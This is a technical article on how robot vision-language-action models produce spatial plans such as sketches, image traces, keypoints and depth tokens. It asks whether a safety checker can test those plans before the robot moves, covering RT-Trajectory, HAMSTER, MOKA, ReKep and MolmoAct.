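# Trajectory sketches, keypoints and depth maps as checkable plans for robot policies

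## Why a robot's plan might be checked before it moves

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands for a robot. Some VLAs, and some systems built around them, also produce a spatial plan, which is a rough description of the coming movement as a path on the camera image, a few marked points, or a coarse depth map. The plan is available before the robot moves, so a person or a program can check it against a safety rule, such as a minimum distance from someone's hand, and stop the robot if the plan breaks the rule.

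Checking a robot's plan before it moves matters more as these models leave the laboratory. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented Google DeepMind's most capable VLA to date as a model for real-world environments. The protection a check gives there depends on what the plan contains and whether the robot follows it.

### What a VLA takes in and puts out

Many VLAs begin as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and outputs text, which can include image coordinates but not motor commands. Further training on recorded robot demonstrations trains it to output motor commands as well. At run time, the network receives one or more camera images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint readings, and outputs the commands as numbers. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) used two simulation benchmarks that take seven numbers per time step. Three move the end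 effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm) along each axis, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper.

Most current models predict actions in chunks, which are short runs of motor commands that the robot executes before querying the model again. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chunks limit the build-up of errors, make the motion smoother and spread the computation of one pass through a large network over many control steps. The model in *The Layer Mystery of VLA* predicts 16 steps at once, or 112 numbers. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a version of their VLA for two-armed robots on chunks of 30 steps, covering one second of motion.

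These numbers are hard for a person to interpret. Each of the seven lies between −1 and 1, on a scale set by the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. If those percentiles for a sideways shift were −2 cm and +3 cm, an output of 0.4 would mean 1.5 cm to one side. To work out where the gripper would go, a reader would have to convert every value this way and add the shifts to the gripper's current position. Other models' outputs are no easier to read. RT-2, an early VLA from Google, divides each dimension into 256 bins and writes an action as a string of integers. Fang and colleagues' two-armed model outputs joint positions, so a reader also needs the arm's geometry to locate a gripper. None of these formats refers to the mug, the table or the person standing beside it.

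A program can check the commands themselves, which is sensible, but a chunk of commands lasts only about a second and often ends well before the part of the movement that matters.

### A path of five points

Suppose a camera looks down at an angle on a kitchen table and takes an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high. A mug stands on the left, an open laptop lies in the middle, and there is a dish rack on the right. The instruction is to put the mug in the rack. Before anything moves, the model outputs five pairs of numbers:

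(100, 120), (170, 340), (300, 300), (440, 300), (560, 220)

The first pair of coordinates marks the gripper's current position in the image, the second falls on the mug, the next two fall on the laptop, and the last falls on the rack. If straight lines are drawn between these points on the photograph, anyone can see that the robot is about to carry the mug across the laptop.

Real models use almost exactly this format. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that writes a visual trace, a short list of image points that the model predicts its end effector will pass through. The trace has one to five points, with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 255 rather than in pixels. The first point is the end effector's current position. In the training data, the other points are its later positions, sampled at even intervals up to the last frame of the episode. The trace can therefore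 extend to the end of the task, while a chunk extends one second ahead. The Allen Institute for AI's announcement, *MolmoAct* (2025), recommends overlaying the trace on the image as a preview, so that users can correct mistakes or prevent unwanted behaviour.

Several other representations resemble traces. A trajectory sketch is also a rough path on an image, but a person or another model draws it and the policy receives it as input. Keypoints mark single spots, such as a handle or a place to put something down. Depth tokens are discrete symbols that a model outputs to represent a coarse depth map of the scene. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists eight kinds of output that VLAs produce, either as steps toward a movement or as the movement itself: language descriptions, code, affordances (places where an object can be acted on), trajectories, goal states, latent representations,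 raw actions and reasoning. A geometric rule needs positions, which affordances and trajectories supply most directly. A latent representation is a list of internal values with no fixed meaning, so a checker can't use it unless another network decodes it.

### What a camera keeps and what it loses

A safety rule speaks of centimetres and a trace speaks of pixels. The usual bridge between them is the pinhole camera model, which treats the camera as a box where all light enters through one tiny hole. Measure a point's position from that hole: *X* metres to the right, *Y* metres down and *Z* metres straight ahead. The point then appears in the image at

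*u* = *f* · *X* / *Z* + *c*<sub>x</sub>  and  *v* = *f* · *Y* / *Z* + *c*<sub>y</sub>

Here *u* counts pixels from the left edge and *v* counts pixels from the top. The focal length *f*, also in pixels, sets the magnification. The image centre (*c*<sub>x</sub>, *c*<sub>y</sub>) is the pixel straight ahead of the camera, usually near the middle of the picture.

With a focal length of 600 pixels and an image centre of (320, 240), a point 0.20 m to the right, 0.10 m down and 1.00 m ahead lands at *u* = 600 × 0.20 + 320 = 440 and *v* = 600 × 0.10 + 240 = 300, which is the fourth point of the path over the kitchen table. A point 0.16 m to the right, 0.08 m down and 0.80 m ahead also lands on (440, 300), though it is about 20 cm from the first. Division by *Z* removes the distance information, so a single pixel corresponds to a whole line of positions running outward from the lens. To recover one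 position, a checker needs a depth value from another source. Converting image points into 3D positions with a depth value and the camera's calibration is called lifting.

The last thing needed is the camera's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the robot. A rotation **R** and a shift **t** convert a position **p** in the robot's coordinates to **Rp** + **t** in the camera's coordinates, and the inverse operation converts it back. Engineers call the pose the camera's extrinsic parameters, and the focal length and image centre its intrinsic parameters.

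Robot researchers use the model both to project 3D points into an image and to lift image points into 3D. In *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches*, Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023) projected recorded 3D gripper positions into the camera image to make training sketches, assuming that neither the camera nor the robot's base moved during an episode. In *JAMB*, Xiao, Meng and Held (2026) used depth estimates from a stereo camera to lift 2D point tracks from video into a common 3D frame.

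### Three ways of connecting the plan to the action

The same five points can relate to the motor commands in quite different ways. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these arrangements within one family of models, and its designs cover most of the possibilities.

In the first arrangement, a separate model makes the plan and passes it to a controller. Gao and colleagues call this hierarchical, meaning that it uses two networks with no training signal running between them. A checker at the interface between the networks can block a bad plan before it reaches the controller. RT-Trajectory, the policy Gu and colleagues trained on their sketches, works as such a controller when another model draws the sketch.

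In the second, one model writes the plan and then the action. MolmoAct does this, and so does the model in *Guide, Think, Act* (2026), which predicts a list of 2D waypoints for the end effector before a further module produces the commands. The probability of a plan and an action together splits into two factors:

*p*(plan, action | image, instruction) = *p*(plan | image, instruction) × *p*(action | plan, image, instruction)

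The second factor includes the plan, so the plan can shape the action. But it also includes the image, so the network could compute the action from the image and give the plan little weight. The same is true of a separate controller that sees the camera image.

In the third, one model outputs plan and action side by side. The simplest version has a shared encoder and two output modules, or heads. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a dissertation on verifiable robots, uses such a model as a baseline, with one head for actions and the other for predicates (statements about the outcome). The two heads work independently at run time, so nothing at that stage keeps them consistent. In the formula, the second factor no longer includes the plan. In Gao and colleagues' "implicit planning", the planning heads serve only to improve training and do not run when the robot acts.

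Some designs fall between these. Xiao and colleagues' JAMB generates a two-armed robot's actions and the future 3D tracks of points in the scene in one process, where each can influence the other at every step. Across 16 simulated tasks it succeeded 83.4% of the time, 23.9 percentage points above the strongest competing method. The robot executes only the actions, and the tracks are kept for analysis and visualization. The network in *DreamTrajectory* (2026) lets the planned trajectory influence the action but not the reverse. It finishes both at the same time, though, so a checker can see the plan only once the commands exist.

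The effect of correcting a plan depends on how the plan and the action are connected. Suppose the checker replaces the path across the laptop with one that goes around it. If a separate controller carries out the plan, it receives the new path. A model that plans first can continue from the new path, but its action may not follow it. If two independent heads produce the plan and the action, the replacement changes nothing, because the action never depended on the path. The checker's only useful option is then to reject the action along with the plan, which assumes that the two described the same movement.

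A plan can also improve a robot's performance without determining its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that helps a policy from reasoning that produces its action, where the action is generated "through the trace rather than alongside it". A faithful plan determines the action, so changing the plan changes the action to match. Writing the plan first does not guarantee this. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) altered the written reasoning of a VLA called DeepThinkVLA, and the actions changed, but not reliably in the direction the new text indicated. A path drawn on an image might constrain the action more closely than words do, but producing the path first would not establish that.

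### Two conditions for a useful check

Checking a spatial plan is useful if the plan contains the information needed to apply the rule and the robot follows the plan. The kitchen table example shows how the check fails when either condition is not met.

Suppose the gripper and its load must keep a clearance of at least 10 cm from the laptop. Clearance is the smallest distance between the moving robot, including its load, and an obstacle or person. The fourth point of the path is at pixel (440, 300). If the laptop's surface at that pixel is 1.00 m from the camera, the gripper might be scraping the keyboard or passing about 20 cm from that spot, and the drawing would be the same. A checker with only the drawing must either guess or forbid every path that crosses the laptop in the image, including harmless ones. Missing depth can also hinder the policy that follows the sketch. Gu and colleagues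 found that, with flat sketches, their policy had difficulty working out the right height for picking an object off a chair. Sketches that encoded height in colour raised its success on seven unfamiliar skills from 50% to 67%.

Suppose the plan now includes heights and takes the mug around the laptop with 30 cm to spare. The check correctly passes it, but the arm doesn't follow the plan. Instead, it carries the mug straight across at a low height and knocks the screen.

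*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) documents this kind of failure with a written plan. Told to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket, the model correctly wrote that the soup was the next thing to pick up, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks the model's written plans were right every time, and most failures came from the part of the model that turns the plan into motion. A checker that read only those plans would have approved most of the failed runs. Gao and colleagues tested other kinds of plan, including visual ones, and also found that learning to act was consistently harder than learning to plan. Both results come from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and may not hold in real kitchens. But they suggest that the second condition, that the robot's motion follows its plan, is more likely to fail, and nobody can verify that condition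 by looking at the plan.

### From sketches to self-written traces

In 2023 the plan came from outside the policy. Gu and colleagues' policy received sketches that were drawn by a person, converted from a video of human hands, or generated by a language model or an image generator. By 2025 general-purpose models could supply the path. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* describes prompting a VLM for a trajectory as a sequence of points. That August, MolmoAct combined depth map, trace and action in a single model. In September Google DeepMind (2025) paired a reasoning model that points and predicts trajectories with a VLA that "thinks before acting". The models of 2026 differ in how they use plans, partly because planning takes time. Fang and colleagues complain that earlier systems generate hundreds of tokens, or whole predicted images, before producing a single action.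 Their reasoning variant generates depth tokens before it acts, and updates only those for regions of the scene that have changed. *Guide, Think, Act* keeps the 2D path and lets users steer it with their own trace. *SeeTraceAct* (2026) uses traces to train its policy and then discards the component that draws them, so there is no path to check.

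## Sketches, paths and keypoints passed to a separate controller

When one component makes a plan and another carries it out, the plan must pass between them in a fixed format, which determines what a checker can read. Controllers differ in how closely they follow the plan. Some are neural networks that use a drawn line as a hint, while others are numerical solvers that compute the motion from the plan, so the motion can deviate from it much less.

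### Sketches made in hindsight

RT-Trajectory dates from 2023, and later designs still use its drawing conventions. Gu and colleagues trained the policy on about 73,000 demonstrations of kitchen tasks, which people had recorded by controlling the robot remotely. The recordings contained no sketches, so the researchers added them afterward by joining successive projected gripper positions with straight lines on a blank image.

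Colour adds some of what a flat curve leaves out. At step *t* of an episode lasting *T* steps, the red channel of the drawing holds (*t* + 1)/*T*, so the line grows redder towards the end. In the version with height, the green channel holds

(*h* − *h*<sub>min</sub>) / (*h*<sub>max</sub> − *h*<sub>min</sub>)

where *h* is the gripper's height relative to the robot's base. A checker needs the two limits to turn the colour back into centimetres. If they are 0.2 m and 1.2 m, half-strength green means 0.7 m. Without them, green only shows which parts of the path are higher than others. Red has a similar gap: it gives the order of the movement and its relative pace, but no speed unless the total duration is known.

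Small circles mark where the gripper closes or opens. To find these moments in the recordings, Gu and colleagues compared the commanded and sensed finger positions. Fingers that stop short of a commanded grip are probably holding something, so a green circle marks the step where the gap between the two positions first appears, and a blue circle marks the release.

The policy receives the finished sketch stacked onto each camera image, but no written instruction. It learned by imitation to reproduce the recorded actions from the images and the sketch.

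Using sketches with height, RT-Trajectory succeeded in 67% of trials on the seven unfamiliar skills, which included folding a towel and turning an office chair. RT-1, the network it builds on, takes written instructions and succeeded in 17%. RT-2 succeeded in 11%, and a version of RT-1 that received a photograph of the desired end state succeeded in 26%. Each policy had 64 trials. Adding height to the sketch raised success at turning the chair from 0% to 70% but lowered success at restocking a drawer from 92% to 67%. These per-skill figures are noisy because each skill had roughly nine trials.

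All of these numbers come from sketches that had been tested beforehand. For each scene, the researchers tried sketches on a separate policy of the same kind and kept the first one that worked, or the last one if none did. They then gave that sketch to the policies in the comparison. An untested first sketch would probably give a lower success rate.

### Who draws the sketch

A person can draw a sketch in a simple program by dragging the mouse over the camera image, clicking to place the gripper circles, and entering heights for a few points. The program interpolates the heights between those points. A sketch can also come from a first-person video of someone doing the task. Hand-tracking software finds the thumb and index finger, which stand in for the gripper's two fingers, and a depth map gives their 3D positions. A language model can write code that outputs a series of 3D gripper poses,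 which the researchers then draw as a sketch. An image generator can also produce the sketch from the instruction and the camera image.

When a language model writes code to produce a sketch, the metric poses exist before the sketch is drawn, so it makes more sense to check them directly than to recover them from the drawing. A checker has only the pixels to work from if the sketch comes from an image generator.

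### How far the policy departs from its sketch

Gu and colleagues write that their RT-Trajectory policy "makes its best effort" to follow the sketch, but that a user may want stricter enforcement in some regions, such as around fragile objects. The policy can't provide this and has no equivalent of a keep-out zone drawn on the image.

A comparison with a planner that follows the same generated path exactly gives some idea of how much the policy adapts a plan. The planner computes the joint angles for each gripper pose and executes them unchanged. On paths from human videos, it picked up objects 42% of the time, against 94% for RT-Trajectory with flat sketches and 100% with sketches that included height. On paths from a language model's code, the planner picked up objects 83% of the time, against 89% for RT-Trajectory, but did better at opening drawers, with 71% against 60%. The researchers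 attribute the policy's advantage at picking to its ability to adapt to details such as an object's orientation.

The policy is useful partly because it doesn't follow the sketch exactly. In one run, the robot tried to open a drawer by its handle, as sketched, and failed. It recovered well by grasping the edge of the drawer and pulling it open, but nobody had approved that movement.

Flaws in a sketch sometimes carry over to the robot's behaviour. The policy failed to place an apple on a raised stand when given poor sketches, but succeeded in the same scene with better ones. The researchers advise drawing a path that rises above the target before coming down. They did not test deliberately dangerous sketches, so it is unknown whether the policy would follow a line drawn through a laptop or swerve around it. They used the Fréchet distance, a suitable measure of how far two paths differ, to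 compare the robot's movements with the training data but not with the sketches.

### HAMSTER: a fine-tuned model draws the path

*HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM specifically to draw paths. The VLM receives one camera image and an instruction, and writes a list of points with horizontal and vertical coordinates between 0 and 1. Between points, it can also write that the gripper opens or closes.

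Recorded paths can have more than a hundred points, so before training, the researchers thinned them with the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, which drops points that lie within a set tolerance of the straight line replacing them. With a tolerance of 0.05 in image coordinates, the path for a short task keeps two to five points. In the 640-pixel-wide kitchen image from the previous section, 0.05 of the width is 32 pixels, or about 5 cm (32/600 m) at 1 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels. A drawn path with 10 cm of clearance could therefore represent a recorded movement with only 5 cm. A checker that applies a 10 cm rule to such a path needs a margin for the thinning error alone.

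The design is attractive because its training data is easy to obtain. Paths on images need no motor commands, so the VLM could learn from 320,000 simulated examples, recordings of other robots and 770,000 questions about pointing at things in images. None of this data came from the setting where the robot would work. Five robotics researchers ranked the resulting paths for 48 image and instruction pairs, and HAMSTER's VLM had an average rank of 1.40, where 1 is best. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, averaged 3.47 when asked for a path directly. Newer general models may well have narrowed the gap.

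The controller receives more information than the VLM does: the current image with the path drawn on it, a point cloud (a set of 3D points measured with a depth camera), the robot's own state and, optionally, a written instruction. Li and colleagues tried two existing networks as the controller, RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor, and trained each on 320 demonstrations. They compared these with the same networks without a path and with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that outputs actions directly. The scores below cover 74 tasks on a real robot and include partial credit, such as for reaching the right object without lifting it.

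| Task type | OpenVLA | RVT-2 alone | RVT-2 with path | 3D Diffuser Actor alone | 3D Diffuser Actor with path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Press a button | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Knock an object down | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Both controllers improved a great deal when given a path, which shows that they used it, but they did not always follow it. In Li and colleagues' failure analysis, 72% of RVT-2's failures came from not following the path, and the other 28% from faulty execution, such as a bad grasp angle. 3D Diffuser Actor received the same kind of path from the same VLM, but only 10% of its failures came from not following it. The two categories add up to 100% for each controller, so the analysis seems to exclude failures caused by a bad path. The researchers suspect that RVT-2 has trouble following paths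 because it re-renders the scene from virtual viewpoints, which can break up a 2D line once it has depth.

RVT-2 performed better when it received the path in separate image channels instead of painted over the photograph. Its score rose from 0.83 to 1.00 in a ten-trial test, and from 0.73 to 0.98 with a new camera angle. This matters to anyone relying on a check of the path, because the input method may affect how closely the policy follows the path as much as the quality of the plan does.

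Li and colleagues note that a 2D path lacks depth and cannot convey "nuances such as force or rotation". The path for moving a mug of coffee, for example, would look the same whether the gripper kept the mug level or tipped it.

HAMSTER runs the large VLM only once or a few times per episode, which keeps the robot fast but can leave the path out of date. If someone reaches across the table after the VLM has drawn the path, the path will not change, and a check done at the start will not have accounted for the person's arm. Li and colleagues list scene changes among the causes of failure.

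### Traces and points written as text

A drawing is not the only way to pass image coordinates to a controller. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, put them in the text of the command. Their controllers are VLAs that accept six styles of command:

- a whole task, such as putting a carrot in a pot
- a subtask, such as reaching for the carrot
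- a basic motion, such as moving left or opening the gripper
- a gripper trace, which lists pixels for the gripper to follow
- a point, which gives the image position of an object or place
- a combination, such as moving left from one pixel to the carrot at another

A point command and a trace command can look alike but mean different things. A trace lists the pixels that the gripper should pass through, while a point marks something relevant to the task, which the gripper may reach by any route. A checker that joined the points in a point command and tested the resulting line would therefore be testing a path the robot was never told to follow.

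Robot recordings do not come with commands like these, so Chen and colleagues generated them automatically, starting from 38,000 task labels in Bridge, a public collection of recordings made with a small arm. One program described the gripper's motion in words. Vision models named the relevant objects, tracked them through the video and located the gripper in each frame. Gemini 2.0, a VLM from Google, used this information to split the episodes into 206,000 subtasks, then restated each subtask in the various styles, producing nearly 2 million commands. During training, a randomly chosen command replaced the usual task label for each frame.

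To find out what the controller could do with ideal commands, the researchers had a person watch the robot and issue commands at least two seconds apart. With all six styles available, the robot completed nearly every task. It did worse with any single style, but still better than with the task label alone. Traces and points worked best for objects unlike those in training, because the controller could go to a pixel without recognising the object by name. Basic motions worked best for tasks about spatial relations and were the best single style overall, while whole-task and subtask commands were never the best.

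When given a basic motion command such as "move left", the robot tends to move left *towards an object* rather than simply left. Chen and colleagues count this as a strength because it keeps the controller within "reasonable" actions, and for getting tasks done they are right. But it can make a safety check less reliable. A checker that sends the gripper left to get it away from someone's hand may also send it towards a knife, if that is the nearest object on the left.

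Chen and colleagues also argue that separating the planner from the controller reduces shortcuts, where a network learns to go straight from the task to the action and bypass the plan. Suppose the carrot nearly always goes into the pot by the same route in the training data. A network that reads the task, writes a plan and then acts can learn to produce that route whenever the word "carrot" appears, whatever plan it has just written. A controller that receives only a list of pixels can't learn this shortcut, because the word isn't in its input. The researchers therefore expect it to learn fewer spurious links between the task, the reasoning and the action than most single-network designs do.

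This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Their two-part system outperformed single-network versions of OpenVLA trained on the same recordings, including several that learned from written reasoning. But it also trained on far more varied commands, so the comparison doesn't show how much hiding the task helped. The controller also still sees the camera image, from which it could infer the task. The tendency to drift towards objects suggests that the scene influences the motion beyond what the command specifies. Hiding the task from the controller may still be a useful safeguard, but it removes only one of the ways an action can bypass a plan.

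Chen and colleagues tested two planners, a fine-tuned VLM and Gemini 3.0 without further training. Gemini chose a new command every 20 steps based on recent images and the results of its earlier commands. In one run, it used a pixel position to send the gripper above a banana in a cluttered scene, then switched to the plain instruction to grasp the banana. In another, a command with a position led the robot to the wrong banana, and Gemini switched to basic motions.

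That flexibility raised performance, but it would limit geometric checking, because a checker that tests coordinates can check a trace but not a command like "grasp the banana". Making the planner always use traces would avoid this problem but make the robot somewhat less successful, as the experiment with single styles showed. Each command also lasts only 20 steps, so the check would cover a short stretch of the movement rather than the whole route to the dish rack.

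### MOKA: keypoints with assigned roles

Keypoint methods specify a few important points in a movement and leave the rest to conventional planning software. *MOKA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, to choose these points for each stage of a task. Three of the points lie on objects. For sweeping rubbish with a broom, the grasp keypoint is where the gripper holds the handle, the function keypoint is the part of the broom that touches the rubbish, and the target keypoint is on the rubbish. Other points, called waypoints, lie in free space and mark where the broom should be before and after contact. The gripper then moves so that the function keypoint passes through the first waypoint, the target and the last waypoint in turn.

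GPT-4V was better at multiple-choice questions than at writing coordinates, so the researchers drew the options on the image. Other vision software outlined the relevant objects and placed numbered dots along their edges and at their centres. For the waypoints, the researchers laid a five-by-five grid over the whole image, with squares named as on a chessboard. GPT-4V picked dots and squares, and a program chose a random position inside each selected square.

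The depth camera gave the 3D position of each point on an object. A waypoint in free space has no surface to measure, so GPT-4V also chose its height, either level with the target or above it. GPT-4V picked the orientation of the held object from a short list that included forward, left and upside. Separate software proposed stable grasps, and the robot used the one nearest to the chosen grasp keypoint.

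Liu and colleagues tested four two-stage tasks, with ten trials per stage. Success ranged from 50% to 100% when GPT-4V had no examples, and from 90% to 100% when it had a few successful runs as examples. Some failures were visible in the plan. In one, GPT-4V confused the grasp keypoint with the function keypoint, and the robot picked up the broom upside down. Because each keypoint has a role, a person or a simple rule could catch this mistake before the robot moved. Other failures, such as the gripper narrowly missing a button, did not show in the plan.

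The grid, however, is coarse. Each square of a 640 by 480 image measures 128 by 96 pixels, which covers about 21 by 16 cm at 1 m from the kitchen camera. A checker that reads only the name of the square can't apply a 10 cm rule until the program picks the actual position, and even then the keypoints only outline the path.

### ReKep: turning a relation between keypoints into a cost

Keypoints can also appear in rules about how points should relate to one another. In *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a VLM wrote such rules as short Python functions, and a solver used them to compute the robot's path. Each function takes the 3D positions of the keypoints and returns a number, which is zero or less if the positions satisfy the rule and larger for worse violations.

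Take the rule that a mug must stay upright. Say keypoint 0 is at the centre of its base and keypoint 1 at the centre of its rim, with positions **k**<sub>0</sub> and **k**<sub>1</sub>. The vector **v** = **k**<sub>1</sub> − **k**<sub>0</sub> points along the mug's axis. If *v*<sub>z</sub> is its vertical part and |**v**| its length, the mug's tilt away from vertical is

θ = arccos(*v*<sub>z</sub> / |**v**|)

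To allow a tilt of up to 10°, the rule is *f* = θ − 10°. As a Python function of the kind the VLM writes, with the angles in radians, this becomes:

```python
def keep_upright(end_effector, keypoints):
    v = keypoints[1] - keypoints[0]
    tilt = np.arccos(v[2] / np.linalg.norm(v))
    return tilt - np.radians(10)
```

If the mug's base is at (0.40, 0.10, 0.80) and its rim is at (0.40, 0.10, 0.90), in metres, the tilt is 0° and the function returns −0.17 radians, so the rule holds. If the rim is instead at (0.434, 0.10, 0.894), the mug leans by about 20° and the function returns +0.17 radians.

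The solver cannot move the rim directly. It can only choose gripper poses, so it needs to know where the keypoints go when the gripper moves. Huang and colleagues assume that a held object moves rigidly with the gripper and that everything else stays still for the tenth of a second until the next solution. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The solver proposes a path, which is a series of gripper poses.
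2. For each pose, it moves the mug's keypoints along with the gripper.
3. It evaluates the rule on those keypoints and adds a large penalty wherever the rule fails.
4. It adds smaller costs for long paths, poses the arm can't reach, closeness to obstacles and sudden changes from the previous solution.
5. It adjusts the poses to lower the total, and repeats.

In a simple form, the total for a path of *T* poses **e**<sub>1</sub> to **e**<sub>T</sub> is

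*J* = Σ<sub>t</sub> [ *w* · max(0, *f*(**k**<sub>t</sub>)) + *c*(**e**<sub>t</sub>) ]

where *w* is the penalty's weight, **k**<sub>t</sub> stands for the keypoint positions at pose *t*, and *c* collects the other costs. With *w* = 200, a pose that tilts the mug by 20° adds about 35. If tilting saves only 3 in path length, the solver will keep the mug level.

The method's formulation treats rules as hard limits that a solution must satisfy, but the working system uses penalties like the one above. If keeping the mug level brings it so close to a shelf that the obstacle penalty rises by 50, tilting it gives a lower total penalty, and the solver may return a path that spills the coffee. Anyone who relies on the system for safety therefore cannot assume that a returned path obeys the rule. The rule is an ordinary function, so a checker can run it again on every pose of the final path and reject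 any positive value. It should check the path that the robot will execute, because the solver tests straight segments between poses, while the robot follows a smooth curve fitted to them afterwards.

The rule doesn't fully determine the mug's orientation, since two points on an axis don't constrain rotation around it. This hardly matters for a mug, but to control which way a teapot's spout faces, the VLM needs a point off the axis.

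#### Where the rules come from

Vision software first proposes keypoints on the objects in view, with 3D positions from a depth camera, and marks them with numbers on the image. GPT-4o, the VLM, then divides the task into stages and writes rules that refer to the keypoints by number instead of by coordinates. Sub-goal rules must hold at the end of a stage, such as the spout being above the cup, and path rules must hold throughout the stage, such as the teapot staying upright.

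The software avoids clutter by removing keypoints within about 8 cm of another. On a small cup this could leave a single point, which can't define a tilt. The VLM is also prompted not to consider collisions, because the solver has its own obstacle cost. That cost covers a sample of points on the gripper and the held object, but not the forearm or elbow. The path solver also ignores collisions within 5 cm of the start and the target, so a rule about clearance would have to come from a source other than the VLM or this cost.

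While the robot moves, cameras track the keypoints 20 times a second and the solver updates the robot's path about 10 times a second. If a path rule stops holding, the system returns to an earlier stage. The *ReKep* project page describes a robot that had already tilted a teapot when someone moved the cup away. The robot set the teapot upright and tried again. The system can tolerate a fairly large violation before it goes back, though. The demonstration code published by Huang and colleagues sets this tolerance to 0.10, which for the upright rule would mean almost 6° beyond the allowed tilt.

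#### How well it worked

On seven real tasks with ten trials each, the fully automatic system succeeded 44% of the time. It reached 69% when a person supplied the keypoints and rules, so much of the shortfall came from choosing the points and writing the rules. GPT-4o sometimes referred to the wrong keypoint. This error is particularly unhelpful when a checker reuses the rule, because the plan can then pass a test unrelated to the danger. Current VLMs would probably make fewer such mistakes.

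Tracking caused the largest share of failures, mostly because a hand or an object blocked the camera's view. If the tracker loses the mug's rim and settles on the handle, the function still returns a number, but the wrong one. A separate check needs a way to detect that a keypoint has been lost.

When the rules and the tracking are right, ReKep has an advantage over drawn paths because it doesn't use a learned policy to turn the plan into motion. A conventional controller moves the gripper towards the solver's poses in steps of 5 mm. The arm may still fail to reach a pose, since the solver plans for the gripper and only estimates what the joints can do, but the controller has no training data that could bias it towards a different movement.

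The same kind of rule can also be used to generate training data. *Constraint-Preserving Data Generation for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2025) varies the position and shape of objects in recorded demonstrations and requires keypoints on the robot or the held object to follow a matching path. A motion planner finds a collision-free way to the start of that path. The rule constrains the examples a policy learns from, but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will follow it.

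### What each format records

Whether a format suits a safety check depends on the rule being checked. Checking "Don't pass over the laptop" requires little more than image positions. Checking "Keep the mug level" requires rotation, which none of the drawn paths above record. Checking a speed limit requires timing in seconds, but all of these formats give at most an order or a relative pace. None of them records force, so a check on how hard the robot may press or squeeze must use the motor commands or a force sensor.

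| Format | Position | Height | Timing | Rotation | Grip | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sketch (Gu and colleagues) | Curve on the image | Omitted | Order and relative pace | Omitted | Where it closes and opens | Omitted |
| Sketch with height (Gu and colleagues) | Curve on the image | Relative; metric if the limits are known | Order and relative pace | Omitted | Where it closes and opens | Omitted |
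| Path from a VLM (Li and colleagues) | A few image points | Omitted | Order | Omitted | Where it closes and opens | Omitted |
| Trace command (Chen and colleagues) | Image points in text | Omitted | Order | Omitted | Only if the command adds it in words | Omitted |
| Point command (Chen and colleagues) | Places of interest, no path | At most a word such as "above" | Omitted | Omitted | Only if the command adds it in words | Omitted |
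| Keypoints with roles (Liu and colleagues) | 3D points on objects, grid squares in free space | Measured on objects; level with or above the target elsewhere | Order | One of a few directions | Where to hold the object | Omitted |
| Keypoint rules (Huang and colleagues) | Relations between 3D points | Included in the 3D points | Order of stages | Yes, with enough keypoints | Which point to grasp, and in which stage | Omitted |

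## Traces and depth maps written by the policy itself

When one network both plans and acts, no separate controller receives the plan, so a checker has to read the plan from the network's output. MolmoAct, the VLA that Lee and colleagues released in 2025, makes this fairly easy because it outputs a depth map and a path before it acts. Its successor, MolmoAct2, released in May 2026, no longer outputs the path. Some other recent models learn to predict paths during training but don't need to output any when the robot moves.

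### MolmoAct's three outputs

MolmoAct generates tokens one at a time, as a language model does. Given an instruction and one or more camera images, it produces three sequences in a fixed order:

1. a depth map of the scene, in 100 tokens between a start marker and an end marker
2. a visual trace of one to five image points
3. an action, with one token for each dimension of the movement

MolmoAct's depth map divides the camera image into a 10 by 10 grid, with one token per cell. Each token stands for one of 128 entries in a codebook, roughly a learned list of patterns that a patch of a depth map can have. A separate network learned the codebook by compressing depth maps into these entries and rebuilding the maps from them. The part of that network that rebuilds maps can also turn MolmoAct's tokens back into a picture. Without this, the tokens mean little to a reader because their numbers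 are only labels, and token 69 doesn't necessarily represent a greater distance than token 32. Each token holds 7 bits, so the whole map holds 700 bits, about as much as a short sentence stored as plain text.

The trace uses a grid of 256 by 256 positions. On the 640 by 480 kitchen image, one grid step is about 2.5 pixels across and 1.9 pixels down, or 3 to 4 mm at a distance of 1 m. This rounding is negligible compared with a 10 cm clearance rule.

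MolmoAct divides each action dimension into 256 bins, as RT-2 did. After general training, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on particular tasks to write eight actions at a time. In their LIBERO tests, the robot executed all eight before the model wrote a new depth map, a new trace and eight more actions. A robot working this way follows only the first part of each trace before another replaces it, so a checker has to test every trace.

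The order of the three outputs gives the model's probability formula. Let *I* be the image, *T* the instruction, **d** the depth tokens, **τ** the trace and **a** the action. Then

*p*(**d**, **τ**, **a** | *I*, *T*) = ∏<sub>i</sub> *p*(*d*<sub>i</sub> | *I*, *T*, **d**<sub><i</sub>) × ∏<sub>j</sub> *p*(*τ*<sub>j</sub> | *I*, *T*, **d**, **τ**<sub><j</sub>) × ∏<sub>k</sub> *p*(*a*<sub>k</sub> | *I*, *T*, **d**, **τ**, **a**<sub><k</sub>)

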